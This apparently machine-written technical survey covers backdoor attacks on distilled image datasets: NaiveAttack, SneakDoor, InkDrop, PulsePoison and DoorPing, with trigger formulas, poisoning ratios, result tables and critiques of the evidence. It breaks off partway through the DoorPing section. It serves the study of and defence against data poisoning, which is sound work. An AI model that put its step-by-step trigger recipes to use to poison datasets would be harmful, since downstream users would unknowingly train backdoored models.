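# Backdoor attacks hidden in distilled synthetic datasets

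## How dataset distillation works and where a backdoor can enter

Dataset distillation, or dataset condensation, replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. An optimisation procedure computes the small set pixel by pixel, so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on the full data. Researchers want such sets because training on them is fast. *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) compared 720 network designs. Training them all on the full dataset took 8,604 minutes on one graphics card. Training them on 100 synthetic images took under 19 minutes, after about 50 minutes spent once to make the images. Dataset distillation differs from knowledge distillation, which compresses a large trained model into a smaller one rather than shrinking the dataset.

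A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give a label of the attacker's choosing to any input that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model handles all other inputs normally. Models trained on a distilled set learn from whatever it contains, so an attacker who can influence the set can plant a backdoor in them without having access to them. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents its attack as the first backdoor attack on models trained on distilled images.

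### One hundred images in place of 50,000

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in image recognition, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the technique, compressed the training images into 100 synthetic ones, or ten images per class (an IPC of 10).

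The computation starts from 100 images of random pixels, each with a fixed class label, and then repeats a cycle. A freshly initialised network takes a few training steps on the 100 images. The procedure measures the resulting network's error on a batch of real photographs and works out, by calculus, how that error would change if each synthetic pixel were slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, with S for the synthetic set, T for the source data and θ for the network's weights:

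S* = argmin_S L_T(θ_S), where θ_S = argmin_θ L_S(θ)

Here L_S(θ) is the network's average error on the synthetic images and L_T(θ) is its average error on the source data. The expression for θ_S describes ordinary training on a synthetic set. The expression for S* describes a search for the synthetic set whose trained network has the lowest error on the source data. This is a two-level (or bi-level) optimisation because every step of the outer search contains a training run.

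Two features of the formula matter for security. It does not require a synthetic image of a plane to look like a plane. And the source data enter only through L_T, so if someone has mixed doctored, falsely labeled photographs with the real ones, the procedure will adjust the synthetic pixels to fit those too, as far as 100 images allow.

Distillation works better when the network's starting weights are fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues' 100 distilled images gave 54.0% test accuracy with fixed starting weights but 36.8% with random ones, which are the realistic case for a set that strangers will use. One hundred randomly chosen real photographs gave 21.3%, and the full training set gave about 80%. The choice of network also matters. Liu and colleagues ran the same algorithm with AlexNet, a convolutional network, and reached 64.9%. Accuracies from different papers therefore don't reliably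 show which algorithm is better unless the networks and training schedules match.

The starting weights also affect what the images look like. Images that Wang and colleagues optimised for a single known starting point often resembled random noise, because they encoded information about that network as well as the dataset. Images optimised over many random starting points showed recognisable features of their class, such as the outline of a ship, though the ones used in the earliest training steps still looked noisy. The paper's analysis of a simple linear model helps explain why it is hard to distil images that work from any starting point. To do so in one training step, the set needs at least as many examples as an input has dimensions, which would be 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Sets of 100 images can still work because the random starting weights in common use behave similarly enough.

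### DD, DC, distribution matching and KIP

Papers on backdoors constantly refer to four distillation algorithms, which differ in what they compare between real and synthetic data. The original algorithm of Wang and colleagues, usually abbreviated DD, compares final performance, as in the formula above. It requires a lot of computation because it has to calculate gradients backwards through every training step.

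Zhao and colleagues avoided this with DC, which compares gradients. A gradient is the set of weight changes that a batch of images would cause at a given point in training. For each class, DC computes one gradient from real images and another from synthetic images, then adjusts the synthetic pixels until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. It then trains the network a little further on the synthetic images and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class and the same network for both methods, DC reached 39.1% accuracy against 36.8% for DD, while running twice as fast and using half the memory. With the small convolutional network that has since become a standard in this field ("ConvNet"), DC reached 44.9%, against 26.0% for random real photographs and 84.8% for the full dataset.

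DC still needs an inner training loop. *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021) removes it. The method passes real and synthetic images of a class through networks with random, untrained weights, averages each network's features for the two sets, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the two averages closer together. The best earlier method took 15 hours of GPU time to produce 500 CIFAR-10 images, about as long as training six networks on the whole dataset. Distribution matching was roughly 45 times faster. It is also closely related to DC. Zhao and Bilen show that the average gradient for a class in a network's last layer is a weighted average of features that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong, whereas distribution matching weights all images equally.

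Kernel inducing points (KIP), introduced in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (Nguyen, Chen and Lee, 2020), keeps DD's aim of matching performance but replaces the neural network with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to stored examples. Kernel ridge regression has an exact formula for its best fit, so KIP needs no inner training loop. KIP can measure similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide neural network learns, and the resulting images also work for training ordinary networks. A network with one hidden layer reached 49.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 1,000 KIP images, compared with 35.4% after training on 1,000 original photographs.

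These differences determine what a trigger must influence to affect the distilled set. Under DD and KIP, it must influence the error on the source data; under DC, the average gradient of a class; and under distribution matching, the average features. Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023) analyzed KIP in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* because it reduces the two-level problem to a single level that they could treat mathematically.

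### Larger datasets

CIFAR-10 is small by present standards, and methods are usually tested for scale on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The nested loop is a serious obstacle at that size. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025), a survey of work from 2023 to 2025, describes several ways around it. Trajectory matching, a relative of DC that compares whole training paths instead of single gradients, became usable at this scale through TESLA, which works in batches to avoid holding the whole calculation in memory. SRe2L and its successors split the nested loop into separate stages, one for training a network and one for optimising the images. Generative methods, such as the one in *Optimizing Distributional Geometry Alignment with Optimal Transport for Generative Dataset Distillation* (2025), use an image generator to produce the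 synthetic set. Many of these methods also attach soft labels, which give each synthetic image a list of class probabilities from a trained network instead of a single class name. Soft labels raise accuracy considerably, but if the supplier of the images also provides the labels, the user has to trust those too.

Recent distillation methods can be fast, but strong compression still lowers accuracy. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports distilling ImageNet-1K in 80 minutes. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 50% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with ten images per class and 58.9% with fifty, but 32.1% on the much larger ImageNet-21K with ten. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) needed 700 images per class, more than half of the original dataset, to match training on the full ImageNet-1K.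 A user who trains on the sets of ten or fifty images per class that make distillation attractive, and expects some loss of accuracy, has less reason to be suspicious of a model that is slightly worse than hoped.

### What the attacker adds, and how to measure it

Most backdoor attacks on images build their poisoned examples with one formula. Let x be a clean image, t an image that holds the trigger, and m a mask that marks where the trigger goes. The altered image is

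x' = x(1 − m) + t·m

with the multiplication done separately at each pixel. Liu and colleagues use a white patch of two by two pixels in the bottom right corner. In a 32-by-32 image the mask is then 1 at those four pixels and 0 at the other 1,020. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that a corner pixel has the value 0.3. Inside the patch the formula gives 0.3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the pixel turns white. A pixel of the same brightness elsewhere gives 0.3 × 1 + t × 0 = 0.3 and stays as it was. The patch changes about 0.4% of the picture. The attacker then relabels the image as the target class, say "plane", whatever it shows.

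Chung and colleagues allow the mask to take any real values, not just zeros and ones, so the trigger can be a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. With m = 0.1 everywhere and a white trigger, a pixel at 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.37, a change that is easy to overlook.

The poisoning ratio is the share of source images that the attacker alters in this way. A ratio of 0.01 is common in experiments, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The many altered images have only the patch in common and all carry the same label, so a model trained on them together with the unaltered images learns to associate the patch with that label.

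Two metrics measure a backdoor's effect on the downstream model, which is the model a user trains on the distilled set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The clean test accuracy (CTA) is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and a CTA close to that of a model trained on a clean distilled set, because a much lower CTA would give the user a reason to discard the backdoored set.

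An ASR should also be compared with a baseline. Liu and colleagues put the trigger on the entire test set, including images that already belong to the target class. A perfect model with no backdoor would therefore score 0.10 on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images are in that class. The clean models in their main experiments scored between 0.042 and 0.120, so an ASR near 0.1 on a ten-class problem is not evidence of a backdoor.

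### Three positions from which to attack

A distilled set passes through several hands, and what an attacker can do depends on where he stands.

The weakest attacker contributes source data, for instance by uploading images to a public collection that others later distil. He controls his own images and their labels, and can see whatever else in the collection is public. He does not see which algorithm the distiller runs or how many images per class it produces, and he cannot check whether his trigger had any effect unless the distilled set is published. Chung and colleagues point out that a distilled image has no clear connection to any particular source image, which gives him a strong advantage because a trigger inserted before distillation is hard to find by eye afterwards. They also warn that distillation can dilute a badly designed trigger until the backdoor no longer works. NaiveAttack,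 the simplest attack of Liu and colleagues, stamps a fixed patch on source images and leaves the algorithm unchanged. It therefore needs little more than a contributor's access, although Liu and colleagues assign it to a more powerful attacker.

That attacker is the provider who runs the distillation. Liu and colleagues consider one customer who hands over a dataset and pays to have it distilled, and another who buys a finished distilled set to save the cost of the original. The provider controls the algorithm and can watch the source data, the networks and the synthetic images at every step. This permits attacks that adjust the trigger during distillation, such as their DoorPing. When the customer supplies the dataset, the provider doesn't need any control over where the data came from. The provider cannot see or influence the training of the downstream model, but this limit matters less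 in the main experiments, where that model has the same architecture as the network used for distillation. Liu and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that distilled sets are tailored to one architecture, and a real provider might know or dictate which one. A customer who picked a different architecture would be harder to attack.

The remaining possible attacker is a third party who obtains the set after distillation and alters it before the user trains on it. Distilled sets are so small that anyone could copy, edit and republish them. One hundred colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, take up about 300 kilobytes uncompressed. This attacker sees every image and label in the set and can train models on it to test his changes. He has no part in the distillation or the downstream training. He may also lack access to the source data, in which case he has to find real images elsewhere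 to measure his ASR.

In all three cases, the user has limited ways to detect a backdoor. He can inspect every image in the finished set, but many of the images resemble nothing in nature, so he has no clear standard for what a harmless one should look like. He can measure CTA, but he can't measure ASR because he doesn't know the trigger.

### One poisoned image in a hundred

The most obvious attack is for the third party to poison a small share of the distilled set, as it would any other training set. Liu and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 set of 100 images made with DD and ConvNet. At the usual poisoning ratio of 0.01, one image carried the trigger. The downstream model had a CTA of 0.405 and an ASR of 0.152, not far above the ASR of a model without a backdoor.

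Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the distilled set, which they consider too small for ordinary poisoning to work. This is plausible because poisoning 1% of the 50,000 source images gives the network 500 examples that share only the patch, while the same ratio in a set of 100 gives it a single image, whose false label it can fit using any of the other pixels. The attacker could poison more of the set, but ten images would equal a whole class, and their false labels would probably lower the CTA. A person could also spot the attack, since looking through 100 images takes only a few minutes and a white square stamped on a finished image stays visible.

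This test used one algorithm, one network and one ratio, and it is evidence only against the method of adding a trigger to an image and leaving the rest of the set unchanged. The first paper on distillation had already shown that a small set can do harm when every pixel is optimised for that purpose. Wang and colleagues changed the objective so that the synthetic images would teach a network to confuse two classes while still telling the others apart. Their project page reports the result for classifiers that had reached 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and whose exact weights the attack did not use. After a single training step on 100 such images, the classifiers labelled 45.9% of plane photographs as cars, though this varied widely between classifiers (a standard deviation of 18.1 points). The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, and an ordinary accuracy test on planes would have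 exposed it.

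## Experiments that poison the source data before distillation

An attacker who alters some of the source images faces an obstacle absent from ordinary data poisoning, because nobody trains directly on the altered images. The backdoor works only if the distillation algorithm carries the link between the trigger and the target class into a small number of synthetic images. A small fixed patch often fails to survive distillation. Triggers that the attacker optimises for this purpose usually do survive, although most of the evidence for them comes from experiments in which the attacker has more access than someone who only contributes images.

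### A white patch on one source image in a hundred

In NaiveAttack, the simplest case, Liu and colleagues stamped their small white patch on 1% of the source images, relabelled those images as the target class and ran DD or DC as usual. Each distilled set held ten images per class. They used four ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), STL10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels and ran every setting ten times. The table gives the average ASR.

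| Algorithm and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD, AlexNet | 0.103 | 0.692 | 0.123 | 0.797 |
| DD, ConvNet | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.136 | 0.712 |
| DC, AlexNet | 0.118 | 0.133 | 0.098 | 0.333 |
| DC, ConvNet | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.430 |

The results in eleven of the sixteen settings lie between 0.093 and 0.136, which is hard to distinguish from the clean models' range of 0.042 to 0.120. Four of the five exceptions are on SVHN, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why that dataset would be so much easier to attack. The two SVHN results with DC also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.270 for AlexNet and 0.187 for ConvNet.

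Liu and colleagues write in their results that NaiveAttack "generally performs well", but they call it ineffective when motivating their stronger attack, DoorPing. The table fits the second description better. However, NaiveAttack had little effect on accuracy on clean data. With DD, AlexNet and CIFAR-10, where it worked best outside SVHN, the CTA was 0.646, against 0.649 for the clean model.

A weak backdoor is easier to see in a dataset with more classes because the baseline is lower. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it is 0.01. With DD and AlexNet, NaiveAttack reached an ASR of 0.128, about nine times the clean model's 0.014. The trigger evidently had some effect, though it failed on about seven in eight images. In the other three combinations of algorithm and network, the ASR was below the clean model's.

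A larger patch raised the ASR greatly in some settings and hardly at all in others. The clearest gain came with DD, AlexNet and Fashion-MNIST, where the ASR rose from 0.103 for a 2×2-pixel patch to 0.729 for 3×3 and 0.929 for 4×4. The largest patch covers 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 1.6%. The CTA fell from 0.867 to 0.809 as the patch grew, a loss that a careful user might notice. With ConvNet instead of AlexNet, the largest patch reached an ASR of only 0.560, and on STL10 it never exceeded 0.154 with any algorithm or network. Under DC, patch size made little difference except on SVHN, where the ASR with ConvNet rose from 0.430 to 0.769.

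The poisoning ratio has a stronger effect. Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that the ASR of NaiveAttack increased in most settings. In one series on STL10 with DD, the ASR stayed between 0.136 and 0.175 up to a ratio of 0.05, then rose to 0.990 at 0.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this series to AlexNet in the text, but its starting value matches their reported result for ConvNet. The CTA tended to fall as the ratio rose.

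An attack with a poisoning ratio of 0.5 is very different from one with a ratio of 0.01. In a dataset of ten equal classes, if the attacker picks half of all images at random, adds the patch and relabels them, about nine in ten images under the target label carry the patch. A distillation algorithm could hardly represent that class without it. A provider who runs the distillation can poison at this ratio, but someone who uploads a few images to a public collection cannot come near it.

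### The dilution hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest that NaiveAttack fails because distillation compresses information. They add that the distillation algorithm may treat part of the backdoor as noise, since the attacker has not changed the algorithm's objective and cannot adjust the trigger to suit it. This idea is often called dilution.

Some arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose that an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and picks them evenly from all ten classes, with "plane" as the target. The plane class had 5,000 images, of which 50 now carry the patch. Another 450 patched images join from the other classes. The class then has 5,450 images, and 500 of them, about 9%, carry the patch. Distribution matching compares averages over a class. If it compared raw brightness, and the corner pixels had an average brightness of 0.5 before the attack, the new average would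 be

0.5 × (4,950 / 5,450) + 1 × (500 / 5,450) ≈ 0.55

The algorithm would aim for synthetic planes whose corners are slightly lighter than usual. At test time, however, the attacker shows the model a corner that is pure white. Real networks compare more complicated features than brightness, but the averaging is the same, and a feature that responds only to the patch would also reach the synthetic images at about a tenth of its full strength. Under DD the dilution takes a different form. The objective is the average error on the source data, and the patched images make up one hundredth of that average:

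L_T = 0.99 × L_unaltered + 0.01 × L_patched

Each synthetic pixel has to serve both terms, and with only 100 images available, a change that helps the unaltered photographs will usually win.

Under the hypothesis, an attacker should do better with more poisoned images, a more conspicuous trigger or a larger distilled set. The results on the poisoning ratio match this prediction. The results on patch size match it for DD on Fashion-MNIST but barely for DC. The results on the size of the distilled set are also mixed. With DC and a ConvNet on SVHN, the ASR rose from 0.090 at one image per class to 0.430 at ten and 0.851 at fifty. On CIFAR-10 with the same algorithm and network, increasing the set from ten to fifty images per class raised the CTA from 0.310 to 0.380 but left the ASR almost unchanged, at 0.113 and 0.117.

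Compression alone cannot explain the differences in the table either. DD and DC both compressed the poisoned CIFAR-10 into 100 images with AlexNet, yet the ASR was 0.692 for DD and 0.133 for DC. Using DD with ConvNet instead lowered the ASR to 0.105. A distilled set that preserves the source data well also does not necessarily preserve the trigger well. DD with AlexNet gave a CTA of 0.867 on Fashion-MNIST and no visible backdoor, while DD with ConvNet gave a CTA of only 0.372 on SVHN and an ASR of 0.712. The outcome depends on the combination of algorithm, network and dataset.

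When Liu and colleagues tracked DC with ConvNet on CIFAR-10 during distillation, in what must be the NaiveAttack runs, the ASR stayed near 0.1 throughout while the CTA rose from 0.254 to 0.320. The synthetic images start as random pixels, so they contained no trigger at the outset, and the algorithm never wrote one into them. This counts against the word "dilution", which also suggests that the trigger is present early on and then fades.

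Liu and colleagues offered the explanation as a hypothesis but did not test it separately. They compared poisoned distilled sets with clean distilled sets. A direct test would also train a model on the poisoned source data without distillation, to measure how strong the backdoor was before compression. If that model had a high attack success rate (ASR) and the model trained on distilled data did not, the loss would be due to distillation.

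### Distillation as a filter

If distillation removes triggers, someone who collects images from untrusted sources might distil them and expect any backdoor to disappear. Chung and colleagues begin from this hopeful view, noting that recent studies had shown distillation to counteract backdoors in the original training data. Their own warning about dilution concerns only badly designed triggers.

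The broadest evidence that distillation filters out backdoors comes from *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which used NaiveAttack as a baseline for a new attack designed to survive distillation. *SNEAKDOOR* tested NaiveAttack on the four datasets that Liu and colleagues had used and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It distilled each dataset with DC, distribution matching and two extensions of distribution matching, IDM and DAM. IDM updates the comparison network during distillation and uses stronger image augmentation, while DAM also matches the regions of an image to which a network responds most. With ConvNet and fifty images per class, the ASR of NaiveAttack was between 0.019 and 0.122 in all twenty combinations of dataset and algorithm.

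With AlexNetBN, a version of AlexNet that standardises the signals between its layers, the same twenty combinations gave values of at most 0.124, except for DC on Fashion-MNIST, which gave 0.320. The model in that case had a CTA of 0.172 on a ten-class problem. A model that inaccurate misclassifies so many images that some will be assigned to the target class for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The patch did not produce a usable backdoor in any of the forty settings.

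These figures conflict with those of Liu and colleagues on SVHN. For DC with ConvNet and fifty images per class, Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.851, whereas Yang and colleagues report 0.115. The training clearly differed, since the CTA was 0.480 in one case and 0.699 in the other. The attack may have differed too. Yang and colleagues describe NaiveAttack as adding the trigger to images of the target class, while Liu and colleagues took images from the whole dataset and changed their labels. If Yang and colleagues implemented the attack as described, their version is weaker, because a network can learn to classify a correctly labelled picture of a plane without relying on the patch in the corner. The forty results would then overstate how well distillation filters the original attack.

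Those results concern only one kind of trigger, a white patch. Yang and colleagues tested the same algorithms with two other triggers, which Chung and colleagues had derived from kernel theory. With ConvNet, simple-trigger mostly stayed below an attack success rate of 0.2, but it reached about 0.6 or more on CIFAR-10 with three of the four algorithms. Relax-trigger exceeded 0.94 in almost every case. An attacker computes relax-trigger before distillation and doesn't change the algorithm, so the trigger must survive the same distillation process as the white patch, and it does.

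Distillation therefore removes some backdoors from source data, but it is a poor defence. It worked against a small fixed patch at a low poisoning ratio, but failed against the same patch at a high ratio and against a trigger designed with distillation in mind. Users cannot tell which case applies to their data. The protection is also a side effect, and in the experiments of Liu and colleagues it could disappear when the algorithm or network changed.

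### A trigger for an attacker who only supplies images

PulsePoison Backdoor addresses the weakest of the three attackers, who contributes source data but has no part in the distillation. Li, Zhu and Le presented it in the *International Journal of Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that earlier attacks limited to poisoning source data often fail because distillation either removes the trigger or makes it obvious.

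PulsePoison's trigger is a pattern of Gaussian pulse noise added to the brightness of clean images. The altered image is the sum of the original and the pattern, whereas a white patch replaces the pixels beneath it. The attacker then gives the altered images to the distiller, who runs the usual algorithm.

A signal of this type might survive averaging better than a patch does, but the advantage would have to come from a network's features responding more strongly to the noise than to four white pixels. Both kinds of trigger are the same in every poisoned image while the photographs beneath them differ, so averaging many images blurs the photographs and leaves the trigger. NaiveAttack used a white patch in a fixed corner, which has this property, and still failed in most settings.

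Li and colleagues report that their attack has a high success rate on standard benchmarks with several distillation techniques, barely affects accuracy and outperforms existing attacks. Their abstract gives no figures for these claims and does not name the datasets. The claims matter more than most in this field because an attacker who can succeed by poisoning the source data needs only the ability to contribute images. A group that did not design the attack should compare it with NaiveAttack and relax-trigger at the same poisoning ratio.

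### Triggers fitted to each image

SneakDoor and InkDrop, two attacks from largely the same group of researchers, use a neural network to compute a separate, faint alteration for each image instead of adding one pattern to all of them. Both attacks also start from classes that a model already tends to confuse, on the reasoning that an image close to the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to cross it.

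The attacker in these experiments is stronger than one who only contributes data, because he holds the complete source data and runs the distillation. He could be, for example, a partner in a joint project who sends the other partner a compact version of his data because of privacy rules or limited bandwidth. He does not see the downstream training or know which network the recipient will use.

SneakDoor first distils the clean data and trains a stand-in for the downstream model on the result. It then counts how often this surrogate mistakes each class for each other class:

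C_ij = the share of images of class i that the surrogate labels as class j

The pair with the highest C_ij supplies the source class i and the target class j. If the surrogate most often takes cats for dogs, then the attacker will try to make it see dogs in pictures of cats. He trains a generator network G to produce an alteration for each image x of the source class,

x' = x + α·G(x)

where the constant α and a cap on G(x) keep the change small. The generator learns until the surrogate labels the altered images as the target class. The attacker gives a number of these altered images the target label, adds them to the clean images of the target class and distils that class again.

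*InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of choice, so the attacker picks a target class and then looks for the source class closest to it. Closeness combines how often a surrogate model misclassifies images of the candidate class as the target with how similar its class probabilities for those images are to the ones it typically gives for the target. Within the chosen class, InkDrop keeps only the images to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability of belonging to the target. The network that alters these images is trained with four objectives. Two draw an image towards the target class, one in the surrogate's internal features and one in its output, and the other two limit how much the image changes. As in SneakDoor, the attacker adds some of the altered images to the target class before distillation and leaves the other classes clean.

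The table compares both attacks with NaiveAttack under plain distribution matching, using ConvNet and fifty images per class. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the CTA.

| Dataset | NaiveAttack | SneakDoor | InkDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.113 / 0.632 | 0.989 / 0.626 | 0.997 / 0.622 |
| STL10 | 0.103 / 0.621 | 0.973 / 0.598 | 1.000 / 0.581 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.090 / 0.887 | 0.998 / 0.876 | 0.997 / 0.888 |
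| SVHN | 0.111 / 0.799 | 1.000 / 0.800 | 0.998 / 0.775 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.070 / 0.497 | 1.000 / 0.503 | 1.000 / 0.476 |

The other algorithms gave similar results with ConvNet. SneakDoor's ASR was at least 0.973 in all twenty combinations of dataset and algorithm, including those with DC. InkDrop's was at least 0.933 in fifteen combinations with distribution matching, IDM and DAM. NaiveAttack leaves no working backdoor in these settings, so its CTA can roughly indicate a clean model's accuracy. Against that baseline, SneakDoor lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points and InkDrop by at most 4.5. SneakDoor also worked on ImageNette, whose images are 224 pixels wide, with an ASR of 0.981 under distribution matching and 0.943 under DAM.

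The two papers share most of their baseline figures to the last digit, so they do not independently confirm each other. One figure that should match is DoorPing's ASR on Tiny-ImageNet with IDM, but it is 0.089 in the SneakDoor paper and 1.000 in the InkDrop paper, even though both give a CTA of 0.512. At least one of these ASRs is presumably wrong, which affects how far ahead of DoorPing the newer attacks appear to be.

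#### How much of the success is due to the backdoor

An ASR near 1 means something different for SneakDoor than for NaiveAttack. Liu and colleagues tested their patch on images of every class, while SneakDoor trains its generator on images of a single source class, the one the surrogate already confuses most with the target. The definitions of ASR in the two papers do not specify which classes the triggered test images come from, but the design suggests that they come from the source class. Attacking only that class is easier, but it may still be serious, since an attacker who wants one kind of object misread doesn't need to affect the others.

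The generator also learns to fool a surrogate model that Yang and colleagues trained on clean synthetic images. It may therefore produce adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause errors even in an unpoisoned model. Some of the measured attack success might then occur without poisoning. Liu and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by testing their triggers on clean models. The main comparisons for SneakDoor and InkDrop include four rival attacks but no clean model.

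Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio of SneakDoor on STL10. With DAM, the attack success rate rose from 0.507 at a ratio of 0.10 to 0.782 at 0.25 and 0.992 at 0.5, so the poisoned images must account for much of the effect. With distribution matching, it was 0.881 at the lowest ratio and rose only to 0.973. It is an open question how much of that 0.881 would remain at a ratio of zero.

These ratios aren't directly comparable with NaiveAttack's, because Yang and colleagues count poisoned images against the size of the target class, not the whole dataset. Their main STL10 results correspond to a ratio of 0.5. In a dataset of ten equal classes, that is 5% of all source images, five times the usual proportion, and one in three images with the target label carries a trigger. They acknowledge the dependence on a high ratio as a limitation.

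The lowest poisoning ratio allows a fairer comparison, because a tenth of one class is 1% of a ten-class dataset, the same proportion that Liu and colleagues poisoned. With DC, ConvNet and fifty images per class on STL10, SneakDoor then had an ASR of 0.791 and NaiveAttack 0.106. Different test images and training schedules could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. A trigger fitted to the images appears to survive distillation far better than a white square.

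It is less clear which part of SneakDoor's design explains its success. Yang and colleagues removed its two main components in turn, and the figures match their CIFAR-10 runs with distribution matching. When they used an arbitrary pair of classes instead of the most confused pair, the ASR was 0.995, slightly higher than the full method's 0.989, but the CTA fell from 0.626 to 0.591. When they used a fixed pattern instead of one computed for each image, the ASR was 0.988. Neither component was therefore necessary for the backdoor to survive. In both weaker versions, as in the full method, the attacker optimised the trigger against a network instead of choosing it by hand. The two components mainly improve accuracy and make the alterations less visible.

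The strength of the alteration matters more. When Yang and colleagues limited it to a third of its largest tested size on STL10, the ASR fell from 0.973 to 0.776 under distribution matching and from 0.979 to 0.540 under IDM. The larger patches showed the same pattern for NaiveAttack with DD, in that a fainter trigger is more likely to be lost during distillation.

#### Other networks and smaller sets

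Training a different network from the one used in distillation gives a recipient some protection, but it is not reliable. Yang and colleagues distilled three datasets with ConvNet, then trained three larger image classifiers (AlexNetBN, VGG11 and ResNet18) on the results. Excluding the distillation method DC, SneakDoor had an attack success rate of at least 0.90 in 21 of 27 combinations of dataset, distillation method and classifier. The lowest rate was 0.539, for AlexNetBN on CIFAR-10 with IDM.

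With DC, eight of nine combinations fell below 0.90. Yang and colleagues attribute this to DC, which they think produces lower-quality distilled sets that retain less of both the task and the backdoor. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 reached a CTA of 0.472 and an ASR of 0.865 after training on the DC images. AlexNetBN learned the ordinary task almost as well from the same images, with a CTA of 0.426, but its ASR was 0.000. The images evidently contained the backdoor, since VGG11 learned it from them.

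Distilling with AlexNetBN instead of ConvNet produced more failures under DC. SneakDoor's ASR was close to zero on CIFAR-10, STL10 and Fashion-MNIST, and close to one on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. Most of these distilled sets were nearly useless for training an accurate classifier. On SVHN the CTA was 0.108, about chance for ten digits. A model that gives nearly every image the same label will have an ASR near one if that label is the target class and near zero otherwise. SneakDoor's ASR of 0.984 on SVHN and its near-zero ASRs on other datasets are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor and a defence, respectively.

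Smaller distilled sets offered little protection. When Yang and colleagues cut the set from fifty images per class to ten on STL10 with ConvNet, SneakDoor's ASR fell from 0.973 to 0.874 under distribution matching and from 0.998 to 0.926 under DC, and hardly changed under IDM. The CTA under distribution matching fell much further, from 0.598 to 0.435. Compression on this scale hurt the ordinary task more than the backdoor, the opposite of what the dilution hypothesis predicts for a fixed patch.

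Both papers assume that the attacker runs the distillation, but their attacks make little use of that control. After the altered images are added to the target class, the algorithm optimizes its usual objective. The attacker needs the source data to train his surrogate and generator, but anyone can obtain that data if it is public. A contributor to the dataset might therefore be able to prepare the same images and upload them under the target label. He would need to supply as many as half a class to match SneakDoor's main results, and he would not know whether the distiller had chosen an algorithm and a network that preserve the trigger.

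## Experiments that optimise the trigger during distillation

DoorPing, the second attack of Liu and colleagues, recomputes the trigger patch in every round of distillation to suit the current network. A white patch, by contrast, keeps the same four pixel values while the network and the synthetic images change. Recomputing the patch requires the attacker to run the distillation himself, so someone who only contributes source images cannot carry out this attack.

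### One round of the loop

The attacker first fills the synthetic images with random pixels and sets the trigger to a two-by-two block of random pixels in the bottom right corner. Each round then has four steps.

1. He trains a freshly initialised network on the current synthetic images, as the distillation algorithm requires anyway.
2. He adjusts the four trigger pixels so that one chosen neuron in the network responds strongly to them.
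3. He stamps the new trigger on a random 1% of the source images and labels those images as the target class.
4. He updates the synthetic images with the algorithm's usual rule, using the poisoned source data in place of the clean data.

DD repeats these steps for 400 rounds and DC for 1,000. Only the second and third steps are new, so the same attack works with both algorithms.

The chosen neuron sits in the penultimate layer, which holds the features from which the network computes its class scores. The attacker ranks the neurons there by the sum of the weights attached to them and takes the first. He then feeds the trigger to the network, reads the neuron's output and changes the pixels to reduce the loss

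L_t = MSE(out, α·out), with α = 10

For one neuron, the mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between its output and its target. With α = 10, a neuron whose output is 2 has a target of 20 and a loss of 18² = 324. The attacker has to hold the target at 20 while calculating how to change the pixels. If the target changed with the output, the loss would equal 81·out², and the best trigger would be one that reduced the neuron's output to zero. Earlier attacks on ordinary networks used a fixed target of 100, which leaves almost no error to reduce when a neuron's output is already near 100. Using a multiple of the current output avoids this. The exact multiple mattered little, since the ASR stayed close to 1 when Liu and colleagues set α to 10, 50 or 100.

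The loss does not include the target class. The second step produces a pattern that the network reacts to strongly, and only the false labels in the third step link that pattern to the target class.

### Why the trigger has to keep changing

A stronger response to the trigger counteracts dilution. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where about 9% of the target class carried the trigger, a feature that responds only to the trigger adds about 0.09 to the class average if its response is 1, but about 0.9 if its response is 10. The gradients that DC compares also depend on such averages. DoorPing therefore keeps the share of poisoned images at 1% and increases the effect of each one.

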